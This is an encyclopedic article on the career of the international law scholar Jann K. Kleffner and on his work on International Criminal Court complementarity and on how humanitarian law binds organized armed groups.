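# Jann K. Kleffner: career and work in international humanitarian law

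## Education, academic posts and leadership in Stockholm

Jann K. Kleffner (born in Bochum in 1973) is a German scholar of international law and, since 2013, a professor at the Swedish Defence University in Stockholm. For about ten years he also headed the university's centre for international and operational law. He works mainly on international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, the rules that limit how parties may fight a war and that protect people who take no part in the fighting. His doctoral thesis, which Oxford University Press published in 2008, deals with how the International Criminal Court (ICC) and national courts divide the prosecution of international crimes between them. Since then he has written on rebel forces and other non-state armed groups, cyber operations, and soldiers with artificially enhanced abilities. He has also sat on several expert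 groups that draft manuals for armed forces and their lawyers.

### The law in outline

IHL applies once a war exists and regulates how it is fought. Kleffner explained the main rules for a general audience in the Swedish Defence University's *Both Russia as a nation-state and Putin can be held accountable*, in March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An attacker must distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, take reasonable precautions, and not launch an attack that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military benefit. Some weapons are unlawful whatever the target.

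A separate body of law, *ius ad bellum*, governs whether a state may use force against another state. It allows force only with the authority of the UN Security Council or in self-defence against an armed attack, and Kleffner concluded that Russia had neither ground. IHL nonetheless binds Russia and Ukraine equally. A Ukrainian gunner who deliberately shells a working hospital violates it, although Ukraine is the victim of the invasion, and a Russian soldier who fires on Ukrainian troops does not commit a war crime merely because the invasion was illegal. Human rights law applies in peace as well as in war and chiefly limits what a state may do to people under its control. Under human rights law, police may as a rule kill only to stop an immediate threat to life, whereas IHL permits a soldier to attack an enemy soldier who is asleep. In an armed conflict, both bodies of law can cover the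 same raid or detention, and they do not always lead to the same result.

A state, a person or both can be responsible for a breach. A responsible state must stop the violation, guarantee that it will not recur and repair the damage, for instance by withdrawing its troops, paying compensation or apologising. State responsibility depends on attribution, the legal step that treats a soldier's or official's act as the act of the state. Individual criminal responsibility is a person's liability to punishment for crimes such as genocide, war crimes or aggression, and it does not replace the state's responsibility. In 2022, Kleffner thought that Russia was clearly responsible but that Vladimir Putin was unlikely to be tried. The ICC could take up the crime of aggression only if the Security Council referred it, which Russia could veto, and Putin's immunity would be an obstacle in a national court.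 Non-state armed groups are hard to fit into this framework, which is one reason why much of Kleffner's later work is about them.

### Mainz, London, Amsterdam and The Hague

Kleffner studied philosophy, German and French at the Ruhr University in Bochum for most of 1993, then enrolled in law at Mainz in April 1995. He spent the academic year 1996/97 as an exchange student at Thames Valley University in London and then returned to Mainz. By the time he moved to the University of Amsterdam in April 1998, he had taken exams in legal history and in private, constitutional and criminal law. Amsterdam awarded him a master's degree in law (LL.M.) in August 2000. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* of January 2020, which also supplies most of the dates that follow, his average of 8.5 out of 10 placed him among the top one per cent of students.

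In *The law continues to fascinate him*, an October 2020 interview published by the Swedish Defence University, Kleffner credits his attraction to law to the German legal tradition, with its systematic analysis and formal logic. Before starting his studies, he read Karl Engisch's *Introduction to Legal Thinking* on a summer holiday in Scotland. The book was "very dry and formalistic, but somehow it fascinated me". International law interested him early. It has no central authority to enforce it, and he wanted to know how such a system holds up where order has broken down. He then worked on the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law* as an intern at the TMC Asser Institute, a research institute in The Hague.

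The dates mostly support the impression of a deliberate career given by the profile on his employer's website, though profiles written two decades later tend to exaggerate this. Kleffner was the yearbook's assistant managing editor from January 1999 to April 2002. In September 1999, before finishing his LL.M., he gave a paper in Thessaloniki on the ICC and complementarity, the principle that the court may take a case only where national authorities are not genuinely dealing with it. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the court, was then one year old. From November 1999 to October 2001 he also did contract work for the UN tribunal that tried crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia.

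Kleffner wrote his doctorate on complementarity. He began the research in September 2000 as a research associate in Amsterdam, working on a project funded by the Dutch research council about the interaction of international and national law. Between May and December 2003 he belonged to the expert group that advised the ICC's prosecutor on how complementarity should work in practice. He also reported for the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War on whether national legal systems were compatible with the Rome Statute, before Amsterdam awarded him the PhD on 12 January 2007.

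Kleffner lectured on IHL at Amsterdam from April 2002 and was assistant professor there from 2005 to 2010. During this time he was also a visiting lecturer at Leiden and a visiting professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy, and he helped to train judges from Afghanistan, Iran, Colombia and Sudan. His interests began to shift towards armed groups before he moved to Sweden. From 2003 to 2008 he took part in expert meetings, organised by the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Asser Institute, on when civilians who join in the fighting lose their protection. By 2007 he was speaking at Harvard on armed groups that operate across borders and at San Remo on what "combatant" and "civilian" mean in a civil war.

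### The Stockholm centre

Kleffner first worked for the Swedish National Defence College, as the university was then called, as a consultant in 2009. That same year he became associate professor and head of what was then called the International Law Centre. He initially kept his post in Amsterdam, and his earlier *Curriculum Vitae*, from September 2009, lists both posts as permanent and gives two office addresses. He became a full professor in 2013.

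Sources differ on when Kleffner's headship began. *Prof Jann K. Kleffner*, the Lieber Institute's biography on the website of the US military academy at West Point, lists him as head from 2010 to 2020, as does the University of Pretoria. Kleffner's 2020 CV dates the headship from 2009. The earlier year is safer because he was already using the title in September 2009. The 2010 date may come from the end of his Amsterdam post that year.

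The centre, by then called the Centre for International and Operational Law, studied the law on resorting to force, IHL, peace operations, human rights in conflicts and crises, and responsibility for what goes wrong in military operations. "Operational law" here means the law that commanders and crisis managers have to apply, including Swedish emergency and defence legislation. The centre also taught the law components of the university's other programmes, including political science and officer training.

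Kleffner raised a fair amount of money for research. His CV lists these Swedish grants:

| Funder | Purpose | Years | Sum (SEK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | Commissioned research for the government | 2010–2012 | 5,300,000 in three grants |
| Sida, the Swedish aid agency | Where human rights law and IHL converge and conflict in military operations | 2011–2013 | 2,900,000 |
| Swedish Research Council | Organised armed groups and the law of armed conflict | 2011–2015 | 2,490,000 |
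| Marcus Wallenberg Foundation | Expert roundtable on cyber operations, with a centre at Stockholm University | 2017 | 125,000 |
| Folke Bernadotte Academy | Handbook on assisting criminal investigations | 2010 | 108,000 |

Kleffner's own grants total almost SEK 11 million, nearly half of it from the defence ministry, and all the large ones started between 2010 and 2012. Colleagues at the centre raised other grants.

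The Sida funding, which paid for conferences in Pretoria in 2011 and 2012, also led to a lasting connection between Kleffner and the University of Pretoria. He was a visiting fellow there in both years and taught at its winter school from 2011 to 2013. In 2019 the university made him an extraordinary professor, a title for scholars whose main post is elsewhere.

Three of the six doctoral students on the 2020 list were also at Pretoria. Jeanique Pretorius and Martha Bradley both defended their theses there in February 2018. Pretorius wrote on protecting the environment in non-international armed conflicts, those in which at least one side is an organised armed group and not a state. Bradley wrote on how organised a group must be, and how intense the fighting, before the law of such conflicts applies. The third, Jim Karani, was working on the use of force against poachers in Kenya. Of the others,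 Pontus Winther defended a thesis on influence operations and the protection of civilians at Uppsala in 2019, Rogier Bartels was writing in Amsterdam on armed conflicts that cross borders, and Marika Ericson was writing in Stockholm on the boundary between cyber crime and cyber war. Most of these subjects concern armed groups or new ways of fighting, and few come from the law of international courts, where Kleffner had started.

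Kleffner's interest in weapons probably owed something to his new employer. He had advised a lawyers' group on depleted uranium munitions in 2000, but in Stockholm such requests came in quickly. He spoke to the Swedish Defence Research Agency about dazzling lasers in December 2009, lectured to employees of the arms manufacturer Saab on the law of weapons development in May 2010, and gave a paper on automated weaponry in Berlin in January 2012. Heather Harrison Dinniss, a specialist in cyber warfare and military technology, joined the centre in 2011, and the two later wrote together on enhanced soldiers. On its blog, the Centre for International and Operational Law also lists autonomous weapons among her subjects.

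### Teaching, and a review of the centre

Kleffner and his colleagues developed a one-year master's programme in international operational law, which the Swedish Defence University announced in 2021 and opened in August 2022. The first term consists of five compulsory courses, and the electives include hybrid warfare and terrorism, disaster law, and war, law and new technology. In the university's *Today’s uncertain world requires an understanding of international legal frameworks* (2021), Kleffner argued that comparable programmes elsewhere are often "purely academic", while this one uses exercises and gaming and teaches officers and civilians together.

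The Swedish Defence University's *Evaluation of the Assessment Committee of Education with External Reviewers* (2022) covers everything the centre taught except the new master's programme. The committee found that the centre had expertise no other Swedish university had, and it liked how practical the teaching was. At the end of one course on technology, each student picks an emerging technology and writes a mock weapons review, the check IHL requires states to make on whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The course for senior officers had 150 students, whom the centre taught in groups of about eight.

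Nine people did all this. Five had doctorates, and one, Kleffner, was a professor. Almost every teacher the committee interviewed thought the staff too small for the workload. Most had little time left for research, and the committee feared that quality would slip over time. It was also struck that cadets in the basic officer programme had no separate course in international law, only modules inside other courses, although Sweden is bound by treaty to teach IHL to its armed forces. Students had too little say. The overall grade was "satisfactory"; the only other possible grade was "not satisfactory".

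The committee was not wholly independent. It included three law professors from elsewhere and the general counsel of a government agency, but also a professor and a student from the university itself. The university chose the members on a proposal from the person responsible for the subject, who appears to have been Kleffner. This is a reason to discount the committee's praise a little. Its complaints about staffing are harder to discount, though the centre had every reason to want them on paper. To address them, the committee proposed turning the centre into a department with more control over its own budget and planning.

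### After the headship

Kleffner had handed over the headship by then, and Ericson, the former doctoral student, was running the centre at the time of the review. *Dr Marika Ericson*, a profile from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes her as head of the Department of International and Operational Law, with a PhD from Uppsala. The university had created the department by June 2024, when Mouratidi (2024), who was writing a doctorate on compliance with the law of armed conflict, gave it as an affiliation.

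Newer projects focus more on Swedish law than those funded in Kleffner's early years. According to Uppsala University's *A cohesive approach to legal readiness for peacetime crises, high alert events* (2022), researchers from the two universities are studying how Sweden's rules for crisis and for war could form one coherent system, and the civil contingencies agency is funding the work until the end of 2026. The Swedish Defence University's *Our research* reports that Anni Carlsson of the department won SEK 1.9 million in January 2025 to study the constitutional protection of public service media in crisis and war. Swedish agencies were asking for this kind of knowledge as the country rebuilt its total defence, the joint military and civilian preparation for war.

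Kleffner remains a professor at the university without the administrative post. In the 2020 interview he said he was working on two projects, one on the "twilight zone" of the law of armed conflict and one on the law and ethics of coups d'état. Uppsala University's programme for *Today's Emergencies and Wars*, a round table it held with the Swedish Defence University in May 2026, lists him as a professor. He was scheduled to give the keynote, on regulating wars and emergencies by international and domestic law, with a title adapted from an old joke, that complex problems always have "a legal answer that is clear, simple, and wrong". Ericson was scheduled to give a welcome as head of department.

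## Complementarity between the International Criminal Court and national courts

Kleffner's main work on international courts is *Complementarity in the Rome Statute and National Criminal Jurisdictions* (2008), a monograph based on his Amsterdam thesis. It deals with the core crimes of genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try only a few of the people who commit these crimes, so most will go unpunished unless national courts act. Kleffner examines when the ICC may take a case, whether states have a duty to prosecute, and whether the ICC's existence can lead them to do so. The rules for taking a case are now fairly settled, but scholars still disagree about how much the ICC influences what states do.

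### The Article 17 test

The word "complementarity" hardly appears in the Rome Statute, as De Vos (2016) points out in *A catalyst for justice*, a Leiden doctoral thesis that engages closely with Kleffner's book. The complementarity test is in Article 17, on admissibility. It applies to each case separately, with a case defined by particular suspects and incidents, so a state with weak courts can keep a case that it handles properly.

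The ICC's judges first ask whether a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting the case, or has already done so. If no state has acted, the case is admissible as long as it is serious enough, and the judges need not ask why no state acted. If a state has acted, even if it investigated and then decided not to prosecute, the case is inadmissible unless that state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to investigate or prosecute.

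A state is unwilling if its proceedings serve to shield the suspect, if it delays them without justification, or if they are not independent or impartial. Delay or bias counts only if it is inconsistent with an intent to bring the suspect to justice. A state is unable if it cannot arrest the accused, obtain the evidence or otherwise carry out the proceedings because its court system has wholly or substantially collapsed or is unavailable.

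Suppose that a colonel's troops shoot dead sixty villagers in a country that has joined the Rome Statute. The country's police never investigate, and the ICC prosecutor charges the colonel with the killings. Because the country has not investigated, the case is admissible before the ICC, however good the country's courts are, and nobody has to prove that the government is protecting the colonel.

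Suppose instead that the army puts the colonel before a military court. The judges, all friends of his, hear no survivors and acquit him after two days. Because a national trial has taken place, the ICC has to examine its quality. The choice of judges and the failure to hear survivors suggest that the army wanted to shield him, although the acquittal alone would not, since honest courts acquit people too. If the ICC's judges conclude that the trial was meant to shield him, they may try him despite the usual ban on trying someone twice for the same conduct.

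Suppose a state prosecutor wants to try a colonel, but civil war has closed the courts, and the colonel's men control the province where he and the witnesses live. The state is willing but unable to prosecute, so the case is admissible before the International Criminal Court.

People often shorten the complementarity test to "unwilling or unable". De Vos cites the legal scholar Darryl Robinson, who calls this the "slogan version". It leaves out inaction, which was decisive in almost all the ICC admissibility decisions that De Vos examined. The publisher's summary of Kleffner and Kor's *Complementary Views on Complementarity* (2006), a volume from a 2004 roundtable in Amsterdam, lists total inaction separately from unwillingness and inability.

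### The drafting history and the duty to prosecute

The International Law Commission, the UN expert body that produced a draft statute in 1994, disagreed about the new court's purpose. According to Kleffner, some members wanted it to supplement national courts, some saw it as an option where a state was unwilling or unable to act, and others wanted it to have jurisdiction of its own over the most serious crimes.

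In the negotiations that followed, many governments asked for a strong presumption in favour of national courts, which would have the witnesses and evidence at hand. John Holmes, the head of the Canadian delegation, produced the draft that introduced the terms "unwilling" and "unable". Inability caused little argument, but Kleffner writes that unwillingness caused more because some delegations worried about sovereignty and their constitutional guarantees against double jeopardy. Delegations also dropped a clause that would have let the ICC retry anyone whom a national court had tried only for an "ordinary" crime. If a court in the colonel's country honestly tried him for sixty murders under its normal penal code, the ICC could not try him again for them, even if nobody at the trial mentioned war crimes.

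De Vos concludes from this history that the drafters understood complementarity mainly as a limit on the ICC. The UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda had priority over national courts, and many governments refused to give the ICC the same power. Kleffner agrees that the Rome Statute protects sovereignty and that the ICC's role is to make up for the deficiencies of national courts. But he also relies on the preamble, which recalls that states have a duty to prosecute international crimes themselves, and he argues that this duty underlies the Statute. The office of the ICC's first prosecutor, Luis Moreno-Ocampo, took the same view in its first policy paper, which described national jurisdiction as "not only a right but also a duty of States" (quoted in Opinio Juris' *Complementarity, Catalysts, Compliance Symposium*, 2020).

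De Vos has the stronger case on the text, because no operative article of the Rome Statute requires a state to prosecute core crimes. States parties must cooperate with the ICC, have national procedures for doing so, and make it a crime to interfere with the ICC's administration of justice. The drafters deliberately kept the duty to prosecute in the preamble, where it refers to obligations that come from elsewhere. The UN conventions against torture and enforced disappearance, for example, require states to criminalise and investigate such acts. Kleffner could answer that an obligation can underlie a treaty without arising from it. A government that ignored a massacre might then still be violating another treaty or customary law, but it is uncertain whether customary law contains a general duty to prosecute.

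Kleffner had already discussed national legislation in *The impact of complementarity on national implementation of substantive international criminal law* (2003). In the book, he considers such legislation satisfactory only if it covers all the conduct that the Rome Statute makes criminal. De Vos replies that states are not obliged to copy the statute, because they may prosecute ordinary crimes. Heller (2012), in *A Sentence-Based Theory of Complementarity*, would look at the sentence a national court imposes rather than at what it calls the crime.

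Gaps in national law can still be risky for a state. If the colonel had also recruited twelve-year-olds, and the penal code had no such offence, the state might be unable to charge him with it and the ICC could step in. Robinson's position that broad legislation is prudent but not compulsory fits both the text of the Rome Statute and this risk.

### The catalyst claim

In *Complementarity as a catalyst for "compliance"* (2006) and a chapter of the book, Kleffner argues that complementarity can be a "catalyst for compliance". The new element, he argues, is that states have agreed in advance to a concrete legal consequence if they fail to prosecute: they forfeit the claim to exercise jurisdiction, even over their own officials. A government that would otherwise not prosecute one of its officers may therefore try him itself to keep him from being tried at the International Criminal Court.

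Kleffner expects governments to be influenced partly by fear of losing a case to the ICC. He also expects them to respect the court because they consented to it, its rules are clear, and it gives national courts the first opportunity to act. Its procedures bring it into contact with national authorities as well, since the prosecutor must notify them of an investigation and they may contest it.

The experts who advised the prosecutor in 2003, Kleffner among them, took a similar view. In their paper, they suggested that complementarity could prompt more than 90 states parties to hold rigorous proceedings of their own. They recommended "partnership" with states, such as sharing evidence and technical advice, and "vigilance" where a national process did not look genuine. Moreno-Ocampo went further, according to the International Center for Transitional Justice (ICTJ, 2009), telling the states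 parties that having no ICC trials would be a "major success" if this was because national courts were doing their work.

The drafting history suggests that governments did not intend complementarity to work this way, but a rule written to limit a court can still change how governments behave. De Vos looked for such changes during fieldwork in Uganda, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) between August 2010 and December 2012. He found that the national prosecutions supporters expected the ICC to prompt had "only rarely and sporadically materialized".

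Kenya comes closest to a direct test of the threat. In 2009, the prosecutor used the prospect of an ICC investigation to press for a national tribunal on the violence that followed the 2007 election. Efforts in parliament to create one repeatedly failed, partly because many victims and activists, whose support the plan needed, wanted ICC trials first. When De Vos finished his thesis, no senior official or political leader had been held accountable for the violence.

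Uganda created a special division of its High Court under the threat of ICC intervention. By 2016, the division had tried to prosecute only one former member of the Lord's Resistance Army rebel group, Thomas Kwoyelo, in proceedings full of fair-trial violations. It convicted him in 2024. The DRC held more trials, through mobile military courts. But Congolese military courts had already had jurisdiction over international crimes for years, and most of the push for the mobile trials came from human rights groups and foreign donors, while the ICC was barely present.

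Uganda and the DRC also raise a difficulty for the theory, since both governments referred their own situations to the ICC. Kleffner's mechanism needs a government that wants to keep the ICC out, but some governments are glad to hand over an awkward case. Kleffner discussed such referrals in *Auto-referrals and the complementary nature of the ICC* (2009). In *The Catalysing Effect of the Rome Statute in Africa*, Hobbs regards African self-referrals as a step backwards.

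Sarah Nouwen's study of Uganda and Sudan produced results similar to De Vos's. She found that complementarity had not led to national proceedings, even where governments cared about sovereignty and reputation, because prosecuting had other disadvantages that outweighed those concerns. In the UN lecture *Complementarity*, Nouwen (2019) distinguishes the "big idea" of complementarity from the technical rule in the Rome Statute. The catalyst claim belongs largely to the big idea.

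The ICC was already involved in all of these countries, so they are unlikely to include governments that prosecuted early and never attracted the prosecutor's attention. Such successes would leave few traces. Still, such limited results in four countries make a strong version of the claim hard to defend. In *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the last chapter of the book based on his research, De Vos (2020) concludes that the ICC is not a catalyst in itself and works through its relationship with non-state actors. Kleffner's account, at least as De Vos presents it, is mostly about governments and what they stand to lose.

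### What the ICC's judges have decided

The ICC's Appeals Chamber adopted the same view of inaction as the 2006 volume when it ruled in 2009, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, that a case is admissible if no state is acting on it. Otherwise, the ICC would have to leave cases to states with no intention of pursuing them. Some scholars called the ruling judicial activism.

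The Appeals Chamber also came close to Kleffner's view of forfeiture when it suggested that states can "relinquish" their jurisdiction. De Vos, following Nouwen, thinks both are wrong. Until a court has convicted or acquitted the accused, a state can in theory run its own proceedings alongside the ICC's. It loses its priority over the ICC but keeps its jurisdiction.

Kleffner's standard for national legislation has not become a condition of admissibility. The judges let Libya try Abdullah al-Senussi, its former intelligence chief, as Zawati (2016) notes, although Libya was relying on ordinary crimes in its own penal code.

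The judges do require the national case to cover the same person and substantially the same conduct. In 2014 they rejected Libya's claim to try Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the son of its former ruler. The Appeals Chamber looked for an overlap between the incidents Libya was investigating and those in the ICC's case. The following year Côte d'Ivoire lost its challenge over Simone Gbagbo, its former first lady, even though an Ivorian court had already sentenced her to twenty years in prison for crimes against the state. Under this approach, if the colonel's country tried him only for a massacre in the next valley, the ICC could still take the case of the sixty villagers.

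This complicates the catalyst claim. A government may respond to the ICC as Kleffner hopes and still lose the case because its investigators chose different incidents. De Vos argues that strict readings of Article 17 may "stymie, rather than catalyze" national proceedings. Stahn (2020), in *Revitalizing Complementarity a Decade after the Stocktaking Exercise*, adds that states with few resources find the standard especially hard to meet. Appeal judges Sang-Hyun Song and Anita Ušacka criticised it in the Libyan litigation. But Rod Rastan, whom Stahn cites, warns that without some such test a single national case could block the ICC from an entire situation.

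ICC judges have also done little to advance the cooperative side of Kleffner's theory, in which the court helps states to prosecute. Article 93(10) of the Rome Statute allows the ICC to assist national investigations, but De Vos (2020) finds in *Mirror Images* that judges have paid this provision little attention.

Stahn proposed "qualified deference", in which the ICC would give a willing state a fixed period to build its case, monitor its progress, and take the case back if the proceedings turned out not to be genuine. He saw some flexibility in Article 18, under which a state can ask the prosecutor to defer an investigation before there is a case against a named suspect.

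Later rulings gave states less leeway. Afghanistan, the Philippines and Venezuela all asked for deferral, but the judges allowed the prosecutor to resume each investigation. The Appeals Chamber upheld the decision on the Philippines in July 2023 and the one on Venezuela in March 2024. The judges asked whether the national inquiries sufficiently mirrored the prosecutor's. Venezuela's did not, partly because they focused on low-ranking suspects and did not examine whether the crimes formed part of a wider attack on civilians.

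A state has one month from the prosecutor's notice to request deferral. In December 2025, the Appeals Chamber rejected Israel's argument that the prosecutor had to send it a new notice, and so give it another month to request deferral, after the war in Gaza began in October 2023.

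## How the law of armed conflict binds armed groups and how it is obeyed

In 2008, Kleffner contributed to the second edition of Fleck's *The Handbook of International Humanitarian Law* (Oxford University Press). He wrote most of the chapter on protecting the wounded, sick and shipwrecked, while Christopher Greenwood wrote the one on the scope of IHL. Kleffner took over the scope chapter in the third edition, Fleck and Bothe (2013), and kept his earlier one. The fourth edition, Fleck (2021), has both of his chapters and a short new one on human rights in armed conflict, which Greenwood had covered in the scope chapter.

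In *Scope of Application of International Humanitarian Law*, Kleffner describes IHL as a balance between humanitarian values and military necessity. A party may use only as much force as it needs to weaken the enemy's military potential. The rest of international law does not automatically stop applying when a war begins, and parts of IHL matter in peacetime and after the fighting. In the fourth edition, nearly half of the chapter's numbered paragraphs concern when IHL applies, and most of those cover how fighting stops, through envoys, ceasefires, armistices, surrender and peace treaties.

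Hostilities are enough for IHL to apply, even without a declaration of war, and the rules depend largely on whether the conflict is international or non-international, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?*. Where the law applies is harder to settle in a non-international conflict. *The Geography of War and the Nature of IHL*, an Articles of War review of a book by Nathan Derejko, welcomes his readiness to admit that the law on classifying such conflicts is partly unclear or contested. IHL imposes duties on individuals, including civilians, as well as on the warring parties. In 1945, for example, a British military court in Essen convicted German civilians over the lynching of captured airmen.

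### Why IHL binds groups that sign no treaties

An organised armed group cannot join the Geneva Conventions. Yet Article 3, common to all four conventions, sets minimum rules for non-international armed conflicts that bind "each Party to the conflict", including rebels. Lawyers generally accept this but disagree about why. Kleffner compares five explanations in *The applicability of international humanitarian law to organized armed groups* (2011).

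Why international humanitarian law (IHL) binds armed groups matters in practice. A commander whom the Red Cross asks to stop executing prisoners may want to know why his enemy's treaties apply to him. The explanation also affects which rules apply. A 1996 protocol on landmines requires the parties to a conflict to record where they lay mines, and Kleffner cites this as a point on which customary law for non-international conflicts lags behind treaty law. Whether rebels who mine a road must record the mines' locations may therefore depend on why IHL binds them.

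The most common explanation is that the state's consent to a treaty also binds armed groups. A government can legislate for all its nationals, so if it ratifies the landmine protocol, its rebels must also map their minefields. Both sides then have the same obligations, which Kleffner sees as the main strength of this view. It also fits with criminal law, which applies to people whether or not they agreed to it. But rebels may well reject the argument, because they are fighting the government whose ratification is meant to bind them. In the 1960s the National Liberation Front in Vietnam declared that treaties others had subscribed to did not bind it.

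Basing the obligation on nationality causes further problems. Some fighters may be foreigners whose own state never ratified the treaty. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia has also held that nationality in ethnic conflicts depends on allegiance as well as formal citizenship, and rebels have no allegiance to the government they are fighting. A state's authority over everyone on its territory is a better basis because it does not depend on allegiance.

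Antonio Cassese had objected that if rules bind rebels through the state, they bind them only under national law. According to Theodor Meron, the rules might not bind rebels at all if the state passed no implementing legislation. Kleffner answers that some legal systems apply treaties directly, and that international law can in any case impose duties on individuals without national law. That is a good answer for individual fighters, but it does not explain why the group itself has obligations.

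Kleffner is unconvinced by some lawyers' argument that IHL binds an armed group because it binds each of its fighters. Some of the rules make sense only for an organisation, since a single fighter cannot set up a court or a school system. Common Article 3 prohibits sentencing people without a fair trial before a regular court, and Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty on non-international conflicts, requires the parties to provide for children's education.

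Jean Pictet, who edited the ICRC's commentary on the Geneva Conventions, argued that an armed group's leaders take on a country's obligations if they exercise effective sovereignty and claim to represent all or part of that country. Kleffner likes that this treats the group as an actor in its own right and appeals to its ambitions, since rebels who want other states to recognise them as a government have a reason to behave like one. But the explanation covers few groups. Many never hold territory firmly enough to govern it, and some don't want to govern because they make their money from the disorder.

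In 2005, a UN commission of inquiry on Darfur offered another explanation. It found that insurgents with enough organisation, stability and territory have international legal personality, meaning they can hold rights and duties under international law, and that customary law therefore binds them. On this view, the obligation comes from the community of states and not just from the enemy government, which may make it harder for rebels to reject. Governments tend to worry that legal personality gives rebels legitimacy. Kleffner thinks they are confusing the two, since a state that massacres its own people keeps its legal personality. The more serious problem is that the reasoning is circular, because it derives the rebels' duties from their legal personality and their legal personality from their duties. Custom also leaves out treaty rules that go further, so rebels might not be bound by those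 rules.

Finally, a group may bind itself by consenting to the rules. Common Article 3 encourages the parties to make special agreements, and by 2011 forty-one groups had signed "deeds of commitment" on landmines or child soldiers with the organisation Geneva Call. Kleffner thinks groups are more likely to obey rules they have accepted, and humanitarian organisations can hold them to those commitments. But it can be unclear who may sign for a loose alliance, or what happens when it splits. If consent were the only basis for binding a group, the group would also be free of every treaty rule it had not accepted. Kleffner replies that groups rarely reject all of IHL, and that a group that does is unlikely to be persuaded by the other explanations of why it is bound either.

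Kleffner does not choose one of the five explanations for why the law binds armed groups. He expects international criminal tribunals to rely on the state's power to legislate, because they need rules that applied whether or not the group accepted them. Organisations trying to improve a group's conduct during a war may do better by appealing to its governmental role, its legal personality or its consent. All five explanations have weaknesses, which he attributes to states still making the law largely without the groups. He wants people to see armed groups as "executors of a law that is also their own".

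This is sensible advice for negotiators, but it works less well as an answer to a legal question. An aid worker who relies on consent may have to concede that the rebels have no duty to map their mines, while an inquiry after the war may find that they did. An argument that persuades a commander is also not necessarily correct. One solution is to treat consent as an extra reason to obey rules that apply anyway. The Darfur commission did something like this when it relied on the rebels' agreements as well as on their legal personality. Kleffner sees a risk there too, because a group told that its consent is irrelevant may take less care to follow the rules it did accept.

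### Islamic State and its morality police

If the group has obligations of its own, lawyers need a way to tell which acts are the group's. States have rules of attribution for this, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001. No such rules exist for armed groups, and no court can hear a case against them as groups. In *Responsibility of Organized Armed Groups Controlling Territory* (2021), Katharine Fortin, a lawyer at Utrecht University, and Kleffner try to adapt the state rules, using Islamic State as their test case.

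The UN commission of inquiry on Syria shows why they think such rules are necessary. It often blamed abuses on "some anti-government armed groups" without naming any. It did attribute the acts of Islamic State's fighters, police and courts to the group, but never gave a legal basis for doing so. Prosecuting individuals, the subject of Kleffner's earlier work on the ICC, does not solve this problem. Courts have tried few Islamic State members relative to the scale of the crimes, and some breaches of IHL are not crimes. For example, a commander who fails to take precautions to spare civilians breaks IHL but does not necessarily commit a war crime.

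Islamic State looked more like a state than most armed groups do. By 2014 it controlled an area about twice the size of the Netherlands, and at its peak 10 to 15 million people lived under its rule. It had more than a dozen departments resembling ministries, and it collected taxes, licensed pharmacies and regulated fishing. Neither Syria nor Iraq had ratified Additional Protocol II, so the applicable IHL was common Article 3 and customary law. Fortin and Kleffner also see a strong case that human rights law applied, particularly while the group was governing. IHL offers little protection for everyday needs such as registering a birth or moving freely between towns.

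Suppose that an officer of Al-Hisbah, Islamic State's morality police, beats a shopkeeper for selling cigarettes, which the group had banned. Under the rules for states, the acts of a state organ count as acts of the state. National law usually shows which bodies are organs. Rebels may have no such law, or none that outsiders can find, but a body can also become an organ through practice or through complete dependence on the authority above it. Al-Hisbah was part of the group's administration, with internal rules and recognised tasks, so Fortin and Kleffner would attribute the beating to Islamic State. They would also attribute to it the acts of Syrian and Iraqi government offices that it took over and ran, such as Iraq's agriculture directorate.

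Responsibility for affiliates is harder to determine. A state can be responsible for outsiders whom it instructs, directs or controls, but international courts have disagreed about how much control is required. Under the stricter "effective control" test, the leadership in Syria and Iraq would be responsible for an attack by the Libyan branch only if it gave specific instructions or controlled that operation. Under the "overall control" test, it would be responsible if it equipped or paid the branch and also helped to coordinate and plan its general military activity.

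Groups in Nigeria and the Philippines, and a number of individuals, also pledged allegiance to Islamic State. A pledge alone does not make their acts those of Islamic State, since anyone could then make it responsible for their acts simply by pledging allegiance. A state does become responsible for conduct that it clearly acknowledges and adopts as its own. Islamic State sometimes came close to this when its news outlet called an attacker a "soldier of the caliphate" after the attack. The effect of accepting a whole group's pledge is less clear, and the paper leaves open whether it covers everything the group had done, only particular operations, or even what the group did later.

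Fortin and Kleffner limit the analogy between states and armed groups. States have a recognised right to exist and deal with one another as legal equals, while armed groups have no such right, and states may suppress them. Armed groups also differ widely and change over time. The analogy fits Islamic State best from about 2014, when it was building institutions on territory it firmly held, until it lost that control. It fits less well when the group was a rebel force before then and a guerrilla force afterwards. In an interview with the Swedish Defence University, Kleffner said that one "cannot simply transpose" the rules for states and has to adjust them to each kind of group.

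This caution is justified, but it means the proposal works best for groups that govern, and most do not. Kleffner had found much the same limit in Pictet's explanation. The chapter also does not work out who would pay reparations, or what happens to a claim once the group has ceased to exist, though it acknowledges both problems. Attribution could still be useful without a court. Geneva Call, for instance, cannot judge whether a group has kept its promise on landmines unless it knows whose mines count as the group's.

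### Compliance

To mark the seventieth anniversary of the Geneva Conventions, Kleffner published an article on compliance in 2020 in the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*, which he had helped to edit two decades earlier. As he describes it in the Swedish Defence University's *How can compliance with the law of armed conflict be improved?*, the article begins with a call for an honest review of how well existing methods work, such as teaching soldiers IHL. He wants lawyers to consult sociologists and psychologists about why people obey or break the rules, and to promise less, because the pressures that lead to violations in war are strong.

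Kleffner identifies three problems with compliance. Most wars today involve armed groups, but most compliance mechanisms were built for states. Governments and institutions put more effort into punishing offenders than into preventing offences. Lawyers have also come to focus on individuals, although people commit violations as members of armies and armed groups, and often suffer them as members of a religious or ethnic community.

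The second point is in tension with Kleffner's early work, in which the threat of an ICC trial was supposed to make states prosecute. He has not rejected trials, and says that individual and collective responsibility both need attention. But the article is a normative analysis and a research proposal. It does not measure whether prevention works better than punishment, which the review he asks for would have to find out.

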